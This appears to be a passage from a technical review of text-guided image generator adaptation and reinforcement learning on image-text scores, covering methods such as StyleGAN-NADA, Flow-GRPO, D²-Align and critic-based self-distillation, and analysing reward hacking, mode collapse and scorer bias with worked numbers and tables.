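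The right k, the number of layers allowed to change, depends on the task. It is 18 for sketches (every layer of the face generator), 12 for turning people into werewolves, and 3 for turning dogs into other animals. A texture change typically takes 300 training steps, or about three minutes on one graphics card. Turning one animal into another takes about 2,000 steps and some further training, roughly six hours in all.

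Much of that extra time goes to training a second network. After training from "Dog" to "Cat", the generator produced cats, dogs and animals in between. Gal and colleagues then trained this second network, a latent mapper, to move every latent code into the region that gives cats. The mapper sometimes opened the animals' mouths and enlarged their tongues, so the researchers added a penalty for those changes.

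### Quality and diversity

Gal and colleagues compared cat pictures from their generator, retrained using only text, with those from generators that other methods had retrained on 5, 10 or 100 real cat pictures. They showed 218 people pairs of pictures and collected 1,200 choices of the better cat. The text-only generator beat most of the methods that used 5 or 10 pictures. This is good evidence that its pictures look like cats, but the test covered only one pair of domains, and judging one picture from each generator at a time can't reveal mode collapse.

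They measured diversity with LPIPS, which uses a neural network's internal features to measure how different two pictures look. They sorted the pictures into clusters, averaged the distance within each cluster, and reported more diversity than some methods trained on 100 pictures. Jeon, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Diversity in Zero-Shot GAN Adaptation with Semantic Variations*, got a less favourable result with a similar measure, also for dogs turned into cats. StyleGAN-NADA scored 0.460, and a method trained on ten real cats scored 0.575. The directional loss without layer selection scored 0.402, so restricting the layers contributes substantially to preserving variety.

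Jeon and colleagues blame the single text direction, which pushes every picture the same way. They replace it with a set of slightly different target vectors and train the generator to match the average and spread of the resulting directions. Combined with two further terms that preserve what the generator had already learned, this change raised the score to 0.507, still below that of the method that uses ten pictures.

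### HyperDomainNet

Alanov, Titov and Vetrov (2022), in *HyperDomainNet*, found that the directional loss preserves diversity only at first and that the generator starts to collapse after several hundred steps. They made three changes. Instead of training the 24 million weights of the drawing network, they train a vector d of about 6,000 numbers, which rescales the existing weights:

new weight_ijk = d_i · weight_ijk

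where i is the input channel. They also add a loss that keeps the angles between pictures as they were before training:

L_angle = Σ_{i,j} ( cos(frozen_i, frozen_j) − cos(trained_i, trained_j) )²

where frozen_i and trained_i are the CLIP vectors of the two copies' pictures for code i. In the first example above, the two dogs have a cosine of −0.28 and the repeated cat has a cosine of 1 with itself, so collapse now costs an extra 1.64 for that pair. With the second, more similar pair of dogs, the extra cost is only about 0.006.

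The last change is a separate network that takes the CLIP vector of a target text and predicts d. Alanov and colleagues trained one such network on 20 domains at once and another on over a thousand combinations of styles, media and artists. The second gave sensible results for some descriptions that were not in its training data. The table shows averages over ten target texts. Similarity is the cosine between the pictures and the target text in a version of CLIP not used in training, and diversity is the average cosine distance between pictures.

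| Method | Similarity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-NADA | 0.270 | 0.196 |
| Vector d only | 0.256 | 0.306 |
| StyleGAN-NADA with angle loss | 0.249 | 0.394 |
| Vector d with angle loss | 0.240 | 0.398 |
| One network for 20 domains | 0.247 | 0.250 |

Similarity falls as diversity rises. Alanov and colleagues call the similarity column "Quality", but a collapsed generator can score very high on similarity to the text, as expected from the argument against the global loss. When they trained the 20-domain network without its extra losses, it largely collapsed within each domain, with a diversity of 0.099, yet its similarity was 0.275, higher than any in the table. The comparison also favors StyleGAN-NADA on diversity, because they stopped its training at 200 steps to avoid collapse but trained their own version for 600.

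Alanov and colleagues attribute the collapse to the cosine in the directional loss, which compares differences between CLIP vectors instead of the vectors themselves. That explanation and the one from Jeon and colleagues both seem incomplete, because a generator that reached zero directional loss would preserve every angle. A more likely explanation is that training never gets near zero loss, and that among the imperfect solutions, a collapsed one has only slightly higher loss than a varied one.

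The compact vector is also limited to targets that share most of their content with the source, such as faces in another style.

### What two phrases leave open

"Photo" and "Sketch" don't specify who is in the picture or which way the person faces. If these details survive retraining, it is mostly because the two copies of the generator share a latent code and start from the same weights. Gal and colleagues found that the details often survive. When they computed the latent codes of real faces and gave them to the retrained generators, the results kept the person's identity and even suitable versions of hats and glasses. Existing tools for changing pose, age or expression also still worked.

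The failures mostly involve changes that nobody requested. In examples from Jeon and colleagues, StyleGAN-NADA gave Pixar-style faces the same expression, a slightly open mouth and dark hair. Cars restyled for the 1920s lost their differences in shape and colour. When churches became department stores, the building filled the frame and replaced the surroundings. Someone who wanted only the requested change would probably count all of these as errors, but the text pair doesn't exclude them.

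Stereotypes are a harder case, because they can be part of the text direction itself. With the target "doctor", Gal and colleagues' face generator produced mostly men, and with "nurse" mostly women. Suppose the text direction for "doctor" has a component of 0.9 for the occupation and 0.44 for being male. An image change that only gives a woman a white coat then has a cosine of 0.9 with the text direction and a loss of 0.1. Turning her into a man as well brings the loss to zero. Because the change to a man lowers the loss, longer or more careful training would only make the stereotype more consistent.

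The word "doctor" also made the faces resemble David Tennant, who played the lead in the television series *Doctor Who*. Both problems went away when Gal and colleagues replaced ΔT with the difference between two average CLIP vectors, one from a few target pictures showing both sexes and the other from pictures made by the source generator. But this is direct supervision, and the generator could then copy accidental features of the target pictures, such as hair colour.

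### From GANs to diffusion models

These methods assume that a change in the text vector points in the same direction as the matching change in the image vector. In *AIR*, Liu, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2025) measured how well this holds across six image collections and eight CLIP-type models. For each pair of categories, they computed 1 minus the cosine between the text change and the change in the average image vector. This mismatch was generally larger for more distant categories. It was 0.285 from Scottish terrier to Bernese mountain dog and 0.576 from grey wolf to Bernese mountain dog.

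From dogs to cats, the mismatch between the text direction and real pictures was 0.54. A generator that turned dogs into perfectly realistic cats would therefore have a directional loss of roughly 0.5, and reducing the loss much further would make the cats less realistic. This may partly explain the quirks that retrained generators share.

AIR addresses this by updating the direction of change during training. Halfway through, it takes the generator's current images as a new starting point, learns a text vector that describes them, and adds a loss for the remaining, shorter change to the target. It updates the starting point again after every further tenth of the training.

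The researchers tested this on diffusion models as well as GANs. For comparison, they wrote a diffusion version of StyleGAN-NADA, and they trained both methods with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns small additions to them. Over 14 changes of domain, the average mismatch with real pictures was 0.55 for StyleGAN-NADA's fixed direction and 0.37 for AIR's last, shorter one. The average CLIP distance between generated pictures and real examples of the target fell from 0.280 with StyleGAN-NADA to 0.251 with AIR. Turning faces into sketches improved a lot, but turning dogs into cats hardly changed on this measure (0.1434 to 0.1428).

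Switching to diffusion models did not remove the old failures. StyleGAN-NADA's loss still produced visible artefacts, and AIR left a considerable mismatch for some targets, including 0.52 for babies and wall paintings. Average LPIPS diversity was nearly the same for both methods (0.516 and 0.521). The diffusion models generate only faces or dogs and take no prompt, so the results may not carry over to current text-to-image flow models. Those models can usually draw a sketch when prompted, so text-only retraining has to add what a prompt can't already produce, which is harder.

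## Reinforcement learning on image-text scores

A text-to-image generator can draw most of what people ask for, but not every time. If one picture in five shows the red cube to the left of the blue sphere, training on a score should raise that to four in five, for this prompt and thousands of others.

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways to compute weight updates. One differentiates the score through the whole sampling process. The other, a policy gradient, needs only the score itself and makes higher-scoring samples more probable.

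### Sending the gradient through the sampler

ReFL (reward feedback learning), which was introduced with the ImageReward scorer, and DRaFT, both from 2023, differentiate the score. The chain rule gives the effect of the weights θ on the score R:

∂R/∂θ = Σ_k (∂R/∂x_final) · (∂x_final/∂x_k) · (∂x_k/∂θ)

Here x_k is the image after step k, and the last factor measures only the weights' direct effect on that step. The middle factor is the product of the sensitivities of all the later steps. If each of 40 steps multiplies a change by 1.1, the product is about 45, and if each multiplies it by 0.9, about 0.015. This makes the signal from the early steps, which determine the layout, the hardest to use.

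A common shortcut, used in Best-of-N guidance, is to score a prediction of the clean picture partway through denoising, but early predictions are unreliable. The method in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a finished picture x₀, adds recorded noise ε, lets the network take one denoising step, and then subtracts the part of ε that should remain.

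For a flow model, the noisy image at time t is (1 − t)x₀ + tε, where x₀ is the clean image and ε is the noise. If the network's velocity is off by e, jumping directly to the clean image gives an error of t·e. Taking one step from t to s and then subtracting the noise reduces the error to (t − s)e / (1 − s). For a step from 0.80 to 0.76, that is 0.17e instead of 0.80e. With this method, the scorer receives a fairly clean image at any noise level, and the gradient passes through only one step.

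All of these methods need a score with a usable gradient, and neither an object detector's count nor a vision-language model's caption has one.

### Reinforcing the better samples

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this requirement with a method called DDPO. It treats denoising as a series of decisions. At each step the network proposes a mean μ for the next image, and the sampler adds random noise of size σ. The probability of the image that results is a normal density, so

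log p(x_next | x, prompt) = −‖x_next − μ‖² / (2σ²) + constant

and its derivative with respect to μ is (x_next − μ)/σ², which is the noise the sampler happened to draw, divided by its variance. DDPO multiplies this by the final picture's score and adds up the steps. After a high-scoring picture, each mean moves towards the noise drawn at that step.

One of their scores is entirely text-based and doesn't require anyone to label pictures. LLaVA, a vision-language model, answers the question "what is happening in this image?", and a language metric called BERTScore measures how much of the prompt's meaning is in the answer. But the score can only reward details LLaVA mentions, and a general description of the cube and the sphere could easily leave out which is on the left.

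Flow models present a difficulty, because they add no noise after the start and so have no step probabilities to raise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, put noise back in. With a step of length h, their update is

x_next = x − h·v − h·(σ²/2t)·n + σ√h·ε, where n = x + (1 − t)·v

The first two terms are the ordinary flow step. If the velocity is exact, n is the noise the image started from, so the third term removes a little of that noise and the last adds fresh noise. In the limit of small steps, the images at each time t have the same distribution as with the ordinary step alone. In practice, too little noise slowed learning, while too much ruined the images, so every score was zero and training failed.

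Liu and colleagues also found that the pictures a model generates during training can be rough. They used 10 denoising steps in training and the usual 40 afterwards, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final score.

### The group-normalised advantage

Flow-GRPO generates a group of pictures for each prompt and compares each score with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

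This number, the advantage, replaces the raw score. Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any step's probability by more than a set ratio in one round.

Suppose four pictures score 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 and 0.284. The mean is 0.2825 and the standard deviation 0.00112, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The advantages would be the same if the scores were ten or a hundred times further apart. The formula discards the scale of the differences, so a gap of 0.001 from a slightly brighter background has as much effect as a gap of 0.1 from a missing sphere.

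This probably makes reward hacking worse late in training. Suppose that, within a group, real differences in quality spread the scores by 0.010 and the scorer's errors spread them by 0.005. If the two are independent, the advantages correlate with quality at 0.89. Once the generator gets nearly every picture right, the spread from quality might shrink to 0.002 while the errors stay the same size. The correlation then falls to 0.37, but the updates are as large as before and mostly reinforce the scorer's errors.

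Subtracting the group mean also leaves only the differences within a prompt, as in best-of-n. When the score is either right or wrong, a single correct picture in a group of 24 gets a large advantage, 4.8. If all 24 are wrong, the scores are identical and the generator learns nothing from the group.

### The KL penalty

Flow-GRPO subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original generator, measured by the KL divergence. Because each step is a normal distribution with fixed noise, the divergence per step has a simple form:

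KL = (h/2) · ( σ(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ )² · ‖v_new − v_original‖²

The penalty is, in effect, the squared change in the predicted velocity. Liu and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using the GenEval benchmark's object detector as the scorer. Other models then rated images generated from a separate, more varied set of prompts.

| | GenEval (scorer) | DeQA, picture quality | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
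|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.63 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 5.39 |
| Trained without KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 4.93 |
| Trained with KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 5.25 |

The two trained generators have the same GenEval score, although one of them makes much worse pictures.

The gains also extended beyond the training data. For kinds of object that never occurred in training, the GenEval score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. The generator was trained to draw two to four objects, and its accuracy on five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48. On T2I-CompBench++, which uses other objects and relations, the score for left-right and similar positions rose from 0.285 to 0.545. The choice of scorer explains much of this gain, because a detector returns coordinates that a program can compare, while CLIP can barely distinguish left from right.

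This looks better than the result for language models, where a study of overoptimisation found that a KL penalty didn't improve true quality at a given divergence. The two findings are compatible. If training maximises the average score minus β times the divergence, the best possible generator has

p_new(picture) ∝ p_original(picture) · exp(R/β)

Two pictures with equal scores keep their original relative odds, so the penalty preserves features that don't affect the score. It doesn't correct the scorer's errors. If a glossy picture scores 0.03 more than a natural one and β is 0.01, the odds of the glossy picture relative to the natural one are multiplied by e³, or about 20. (Flow-GRPO first divides by the group's spread, which changes the scale.) Picture quality has little effect on an object detector's score, but a preference reward model does score it, sometimes wrongly.

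When Liu and colleagues used PickScore as the scorer without the penalty, ratings of picture quality held up, but different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures in a single style. The penalty prevented this and lowered PickScore by only 0.1 points (23.31 with it, 23.41 without). The evidence on variety is example pictures, not a measurement. Liu and colleagues also report that training takes longer with the penalty and that some prompts still lead to reward hacking.

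### What each reward does to the pictures

The most systematic comparison of rewards is the one by Hong and colleagues. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, which produces a picture piece by piece as a language model produces words, for about 3,000 steps under each of four rewards:

- HPS, the preference reward model
- Grounding DINO, an object detector
- ORM, a vision-language model with further training in judging whether a picture matches its prompt
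- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

Training mostly improved the measures closest to the reward. With HPS as the reward, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose while the scores for correct objects and relations fell. Soon after 1,200 steps of this training, all the measures began to collapse. With the detector or ORM as the reward, prompt matching improved while preference, aesthetic and quality scores fell. VQAScore, which was never used as a reward here, showed no consistent upward trend with any of these rewards.

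HPS led to pictures with vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. The detector and ORM led to plain, rather dull scenes with a prominent central object, which are easy to check. The combination was more stable, but the colours were still too strong. All four rewards also produced pictures with broken structure, such as warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why no reward prevented this, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each pair sharing a prompt. People had marked one picture in each pair as free of such faults and the other as containing them. A scorer gets one point for ranking the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie.

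| Scorer | Right | Tie | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, HPS can't be distinguished from guessing, and the aesthetic score is higher for the faulty picture more often than chance would explain. The detector gives most pairs a tie, but when its scores differ, it is right 46 times out of 59, or 78%. A tie neither rewards nor discourages a faulty picture. Ties may also explain why the combined reward still drifted towards HPS, because HPS alone determines the advantages in a group where the detector gives every picture the same score.

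ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own scorer, and it is itself a text-defined objective. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, answers a written question about whether a picture contains artefacts, and the score is

R = P(no) / ( P(yes) + P(no) )

The researchers used a language model to improve the question. It examined the pictures misjudged with the current question, proposed reworded versions, and kept those that best predicted the human labels. One final version is about irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The search used a curated set of about 200 examples, and Hong and colleagues describe no separate test set, so 0.80 may be somewhat too high.

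### Reward hacking alongside real gains

Training can still bring some improvement when reward hacking occurs. Hong and colleagues also tested the generators on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some knowledge of the world. For example, a prompt for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o, which wasn't used in training, rated how well the pictures matched their prompts and how realistic they looked.

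| Training reward | 1B: consistency | 1B: realism | 7B: consistency | 7B: realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |

Every reward made the 1B generator's pictures more consistent with their prompts and even more realistic, despite the faults described above. The larger version started from a higher level, and its results were less favourable. HPS alone lowered both ratings, and the detector lowered realism. One possible explanation is that almost any reward will correct some of a weak generator's many ordinary mistakes, while a stronger generator has fewer to correct, so the reward's faults matter more. Two sizes of one model are too few to confirm this.

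Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in all eight cases, by between 0.06 and 0.19. Consistency also rose in seven of them and was practically unchanged in the other. These gains are more convincing than the result on the 202 pairs because GPT-4o is a different model from the one that supplied the reward. Adding ArtifactReward also lowered the aesthetic rating wherever HPS was part of the reward, which is unsurprising if the ratings had partly reflected the strong colours.

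### Preference mode collapse

A generator can also lose variety even when each picture looks good. Chen and colleagues call this preference mode collapse and built a benchmark, DivGenBench, to measure it. Its 3,200 prompts explicitly ask for different faces, art styles, layouts or lighting. A generator that gives every person the same face is therefore also failing to follow its prompts.

They trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS with several methods. DanceGRPO is a policy-gradient method like Flow-GRPO, SRPO uses the recorded-noise technique, and D²-Align is their own. In the table, face similarity is the average cosine similarity between the vectors that a face-recognition network produces for the faces, and lower is better. Style coverage estimates what share of a collection of real paintings the generated images resemble in style, relative to the share for a second sample of real paintings. Tonal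 spread is the sum of the variation in saturation, brightness and contrast.

| | FLUX.1-dev | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | SRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS (scorer) | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 | 0.296 | 0.343 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 | 0.623 | 0.636 |
| Face similarity | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.259 | 0.251 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.234 | 0.253 |
| Tonal spread | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.352 | 0.412 |

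Flow-GRPO had the highest HPS score and the worst result in every other row. Its style coverage fell by three quarters. Its score on ImageReward, which was not used in this training, rose slightly, from 1.670 to 1.703, so checking with a second preference reward model would not have revealed the problem.

People noticed the reduced variety. Twenty evaluators looked at 80 sets of pictures and chose which of five methods best showed the requested variety, so an equal share would be 20%. For lighting, they chose the untrained FLUX 26.7% of the time and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, the shares were 18.2% and 8.6%.

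The face prompts name an age, an ethnicity, a sex and a physical feature, so a generator whose faces become more alike could also be representing some groups less accurately. Average similarity can't show whether that happened or which group the faces came to resemble.

Flow-GRPO's result here may depend on its settings. Chen and colleagues took these settings from a run that had been stable with PickScore, and the KL penalty may have been too weak for HPS. They consider this sensitivity itself a weakness of the method.

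### Repairing the score

D²-Align changes the target instead of limiting the generator's movement. Chen and colleagues had noticed that HPS rates glossy pictures too highly, and that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers those ratings. Their method learns a vector b with a similar effect. The program computes

e₊ = normalise(e_text + b), e₋ = normalise(e_text − b)

target = e₋ + 1.5 (e₊ − e₋)

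where e_text is the HPS text vector of the prompt, and the new score is the similarity between the picture and this target. First the generator stays fixed while b trains for 3,000 steps to make the generator's existing pictures score as high as possible. Then b stays fixed and the generator trains for 20 steps, using the score's gradient.

When b is small, the target is roughly e_text + 2b. Since b points towards pictures that the generator already makes, moving the target that way may partly keep the generator close to its original version, much like a KL penalty. That would fit the results, but Chen and colleagues attribute them to correcting the scorer's bias. In a blind comparison of all five methods on 100 prompts, people preferred D²-Align's pictures 48.2% of the time.

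**Combined rewards.** Chen and colleagues found that adding CLIP similarity to the HPS reward helped Flow-GRPO but not DanceGRPO. Flow-GRPO's style coverage recovered from 0.044 to 0.133 and its GenEval score from 0.517 to 0.636. DanceGRPO's style coverage fell further, from 0.130 to 0.108, and its CLIP similarity fell from 0.293 to 0.286, even though CLIP was now part of the reward. HPS is a version of CLIP, so the two scorers probably share some errors, which adding their scores together can't remove.

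**Uncertainty-aware rewards.** Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, proposed TextNorm, which compares the score for the prompt x₀ with the scores for similar but wrong prompts x₁ to x_m:

score = exp(r₀/τ) / ( exp(r₀/τ) + Σ_j exp(r_j/τ) )

where r_j is the picture's ordinary score for prompt x_j and τ is a temperature. Suppose the prompt is "two dogs" and the wrong prompts are "three dogs" and "two cats". One picture scores 0.230, 0.228 and 0.200 for the three prompts, and another scores 0.226, 0.210 and 0.200. With τ = 0.01, their new scores are 0.54 and 0.78. The second picture now wins, because the first fits "three dogs" almost as well as "two dogs". With only one wrong prompt, the formula ranks pictures by the difference between the two scores, just like subtracting the score of a swapped prompt.

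Kim and colleagues apply this to both ImageReward and PickScore and average the results. For some prompts they also subtract the variance of the two results, as a penalty for disagreement. The penalty is mild. If the two scorers give 0.9 and 0.5, a penalty with a weight of 1 lowers the combined score from 0.70 to 0.66.

They tested the scores on 27,500 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a 2022 generator, with 50 pictures per prompt and three people judging each picture. They measured how well the scores agreed with human judgement within each prompt, which is the agreement that matters for group advantages. On prompts about numbers of objects, the rank correlation with human judgement was 0.136 for CLIP, 0.340 for PickScore and 0.443 for TextNorm.

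A breakdown of the gain gives weaker support to the central idea, because adding the second scorer helped more than adding well-chosen wrong prompts. The measure is the chance that a matching picture outscores a non-matching one for the same prompt. PickScore alone reached 0.764. Adding the wrong prompts raised this to 0.780, and adding the second scorer raised it to 0.822. Using random prompts lowered it to 0.641.

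When models were trained with DDPO, people judged that the one trained on TextNorm made pictures that matched their prompts far better than those from models trained on ImageReward or PickScore, but were of lower quality. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because they tuned TextNorm on judgements mainly about matching. In a gentler procedure, which trains on the ten best of 100 pictures per prompt, TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons on matching as it lost, with no loss of quality. Training on a more accurate score for one property can therefore still damage another, and stronger optimisation made the damage worse. The comparison covered only 30 prompts, which appear to be the ones used in training.

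**Pairwise rewards.** Pref-GRPO, a 2025 method, uses preferences between pairs of pictures instead of separate scores. According to Chen and colleagues, Pref-GRPO attributes reward hacking to exploitation of subtle imperfections in the reward function. Pairwise comparison alone doesn't solve the problem of tiny differences. If the higher score wins each pair among the four pictures that scored 0.281 to 0.284, the pictures win none, one third, two thirds and all of their comparisons. After normalisation, the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Any benefit has to come from a model that judges pairs more accurately than it scores single pictures.

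**Adversarial rewards.** The discriminator, the second of a GAN's two networks, can also provide a reward. It can keep learning during training, so a trick that works once may stop working. Black and colleagues describe an earlier method by Fan and Lee (2023) that trained a diffusion model this way. That method aimed to match the original data more closely and used no text score, so it doesn't show whether a discriminator would limit the hacking of text scores. A discriminator also needs real pictures for comparison, and using pictures chosen as correct answers to the prompts amounts to direct supervision.

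### Are gradient methods hacked more easily?

According to Hong and colleagues, a 2024 study of large-scale reinforcement learning for diffusion models hypothesized that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the score's gradient. A plausible mechanism is that the gradient directly shows which tiny pixel changes would raise a CLIP score, whereas policy-gradient methods have to find those changes from random samples.

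But this is mainly a difference in speed. If the sampler is random and the score is smooth, both routes estimate the slope of the average score, though the policy gradient's estimate is much noisier. With enough samples, a policy gradient should move towards the same errors. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO change the objective slightly by normalising within groups, which amplifies small differences.

The experiments don't favour policy gradients either. Hong and colleagues note that DRaFT's developers reported images that became less varied and developed visual patterns specific to each reward. Policy-gradient training produced the same problems in Hong and colleagues' own study and in Chen and colleagues'. D²-Align follows the gradient and kept more variety than the two policy-gradient methods it was compared with. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of following the gradient, because D²-Align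 also alters the score, trains for 20 steps instead of 300 and reaches a lower HPS score (0.343 against 0.367).

A fair test would train methods that use the scorer's gradient and methods that don't on the same unaltered score, then compare their pictures at equal values of that score. Comparing them after equal numbers of steps would make the faster method look worse because it had optimised further. Until someone runs the fair test, the hypothesis is a reasonable warning about speed, and a developer who uses gradients should evaluate the pictures more often. It isn't a good reason to trust a weak scorer just because the optimiser doesn't use its gradient.

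## Training on written criticism

If a generator draws a red cube on the wrong side of a blue sphere, a vision-language model can often identify the mistake, but reinforcement learning reduces that diagnosis to a single score. Some methods from 2026 instead train the generator on the written criticism, usually with one picture per prompt rather than a group.

### From a critique to a training target

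*UniEvo-VL* uses a procedure called on-policy self-distillation:

1. The generator draws a picture from the user's prompt c.
2. A vision-language model, the critic, compares the picture with the prompt. If it accepts the picture, the program moves on.
3. Otherwise the critic describes the fault and writes a revised prompt r. If c asks for two red cups and the picture shows three, r stresses that there are exactly two.
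4. The program gives c to one copy of the generator, the student, and r to another, the teacher. Both predict a velocity for the same noisy image x, taken from the student's own denoising run.
5. The program updates the student to reduce

   ‖v_student(x, t, c) − v_teacher(x, t, r)‖²

The teacher and student start with the same weights, so the teacher's only advantage is its prompt. If training works, the student generates from c what it previously would have generated only from r, and users no longer need the critic.

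A revised prompt can still produce a bad picture. *UniEvo-VL* therefore includes an optional check, which generates a new picture from the revised prompt with the same starting noise and uses that prompt for training only if the critic accepts the result. With the generator Qwen-Image-2512, training raised the GenEval score from 0.747 to 0.808 without the check and to 0.818 with it. On the harder GenEval 2 prompts, the Soft-TIFA geometric mean (here from 0 to 100) fell from 32.6 to 32.4 without the check but rose to 35.1 with it. Training with a stronger critic, GPT-5.6-Luna, and no check gave 0.882 on GenEval and 35.5 on GenEval 2.

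Training kept only part of the benefit of rewriting prompts. When the untrained generator could use one revised prompt for each picture, its GenEval 2 score rose by 10.6 points. Training raised the score with the original prompts by 3.2 points, about 30% as much. On GenEval, training produced nearly 90% of the gain from rewriting.

The gains came mostly from prompts the untrained generator had done badly on, while scores on the easier prompts fell by 1 to 4 points out of 100. Some of this pattern would probably appear without any learning, because the researchers sorted prompts by how well one set of pictures had scored. A prompt whose first picture happened to score low tends to score higher the next time.

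### Four brown monkeys

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, a preprint from November 2026, argues that a student trained this way learns mainly to reproduce the scenery the critic tends to add. In its leading example, the prompt is "four brown monkeys" and the picture shows three. The critic's revised prompt specifies four monkeys but also adds a mossy log and golden sunset light.

The critic adds details because replacing only the phrase that failed would leave the prompt unchanged. The prompt already contains "four", so the teacher and student would make the same prediction, and there would be nothing to learn. In all 1,341 usable corrections from the first round of training, the correct phrase was identical to the user's. Developers therefore ask the critic for a fuller description. The default critic, Qwen3-VL-32B, expanded prompts with a median of 10 words to between 22 and 25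 words, and added a setting or lighting in 59% to 74% of cases, depending on the generator.

Four prompts are enough to separate the correction from the scenery:

- c is the user's prompt, with four monkeys.
- h is the user's prompt changed to match the picture, with three monkeys.
- r is the critic's scene with four monkeys.
- r̃ is the critic's scene with three monkeys.

If v(p) is the teacher's velocity for prompt p, the training signal is

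v(r) − v(c) = [v(r) − v(r̃)] − [v(c) − v(h)] + [v(r̃) − v(h)]

The first two brackets both measure the change from three monkeys to four, one in the critic's words and the other in the user's. They have opposite signs, so they largely cancel. The last bracket compares two descriptions of the same faulty picture, so it measures only the effect of the rewrite.

The cancellation is exact if the effects of number and scenery add up. If F is the effect of "four" and S is the effect of the log and the sunset, then v(c) = F and v(r) = F + S. Their difference is S, so the student learns about the log and the sunset but not about the number of monkeys.

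Rewriting a prompt can help because a longer description can make the generator count more reliably, but it seldom helped enough here. When the researchers redrew failed pictures from the revised prompts with the same starting noise, the critic accepted only 7% to 15% of them. Because the teacher usually repeated the mistake, it provided little correction to train on.

Measurements on SD3.5-M (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium) support this account. Across 1,146 failures, the median cosine between the whole training signal and the rewrite term ranged from 0.47 to 0.70, depending on the noise level. At high noise, where the layout forms, only 5.7% of the signal's squared length lay along the correction. Qwen-Image-2512 gave similar results.

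The account holds for FLUX.2-klein, a third generator, only near pure noise. At a noise level of 0.45, the signal had a cosine of 0.08 with the rewrite term and 0.47 with the correction, and the cosine between the two versions of the correction was 0.01. Four unrelated vectors of equal length would give about 0, 0.5 and 0, where the 0.5 arises because the signal and the correction both contain v(r). So the measurements at that noise level don't show a consistent effect of either the correction or the rewrite.

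### Pairing the correction with the error

One remedy, which the preprint calls a cross-author pair, is to add v(r) − v(h) to the student's target. In the additive example, this difference equals F − T + S, which recovers the correction but still includes all of the scenery.

The preprint's own method, Hindsight Twins, subtracts v(r̃) instead. The critic returns the correct phrase, a phrase for what the picture shows, and a scene description with a gap in it. The program fills the gap with "four brown monkeys" to make r and with "three brown monkeys" to make r̃. The student's target is

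v(c) + 2λσ [v(r) − v(r̃)]

where σ is the noise level, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The log and the sunset appear in both prompts, so in the additive example the bracket is F − T. The factor 2σ makes the correction strongest at high noise. For pictures the critic accepted, the target is just v(c), which discourages the student from changing what already works.

A text encoder represents each word in the context of the others, so changing "four" to "three" can slightly alter the vectors for shared words such as "mossy log". The program therefore copies r's vectors for the shared words into r̃, so that only the vectors for the changed words differ.

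### Critics with a fixed style

To test whether a critic's preferences reach the generator, the researchers told one version of the critic to always describe the scene as lit by warm sunset light, another as lit by cold overcast light, and a third as photographed on vintage film. The added instruction barely affected the critic's diagnoses. On the same 800 pictures from Qwen-Image-2512, the sunset and cold-light critics agreed with the default critic on about 99% of decisions to accept or reject.

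With the sunset critic and a fixed teacher, the share of sunset pictures from SD3.5-M rose from 2.2% to over 80% by the fifth round of training, whether students were trained on the whole rewrite or on cross-author pairs. When the latest student replaced the teacher each round, the share with cross-author pairs reached 98% within two rounds, because each new teacher already tended to produce sunsets. With Hindsight Twins, the share stayed below 4%.

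The next table gives the final results. Each cell contains the Soft-TIFA score, followed by the percentage of pictures in the critic's style according to a separate vision-language model, InternVL3.5-38B.

| Generator and critic | Untrained | Whole rewrite | Cross-author pair | Hindsight Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512, sunset | 31.8 / 1.4% | 31.2 / 87.1% | 37.6 / 98.6% | 49.3 / 1.2% |
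| Qwen-Image-2512, cold | 31.8 / 13.4% | 31.1 / 87.3% | 36.9 / 99.1% | 48.2 / 14.2% |
| SD3.5-M, sunset | 19.6 / 2.2% | 19.4 / 82.1% | 16.0 / 99.6% | 30.2 / 2.4% |
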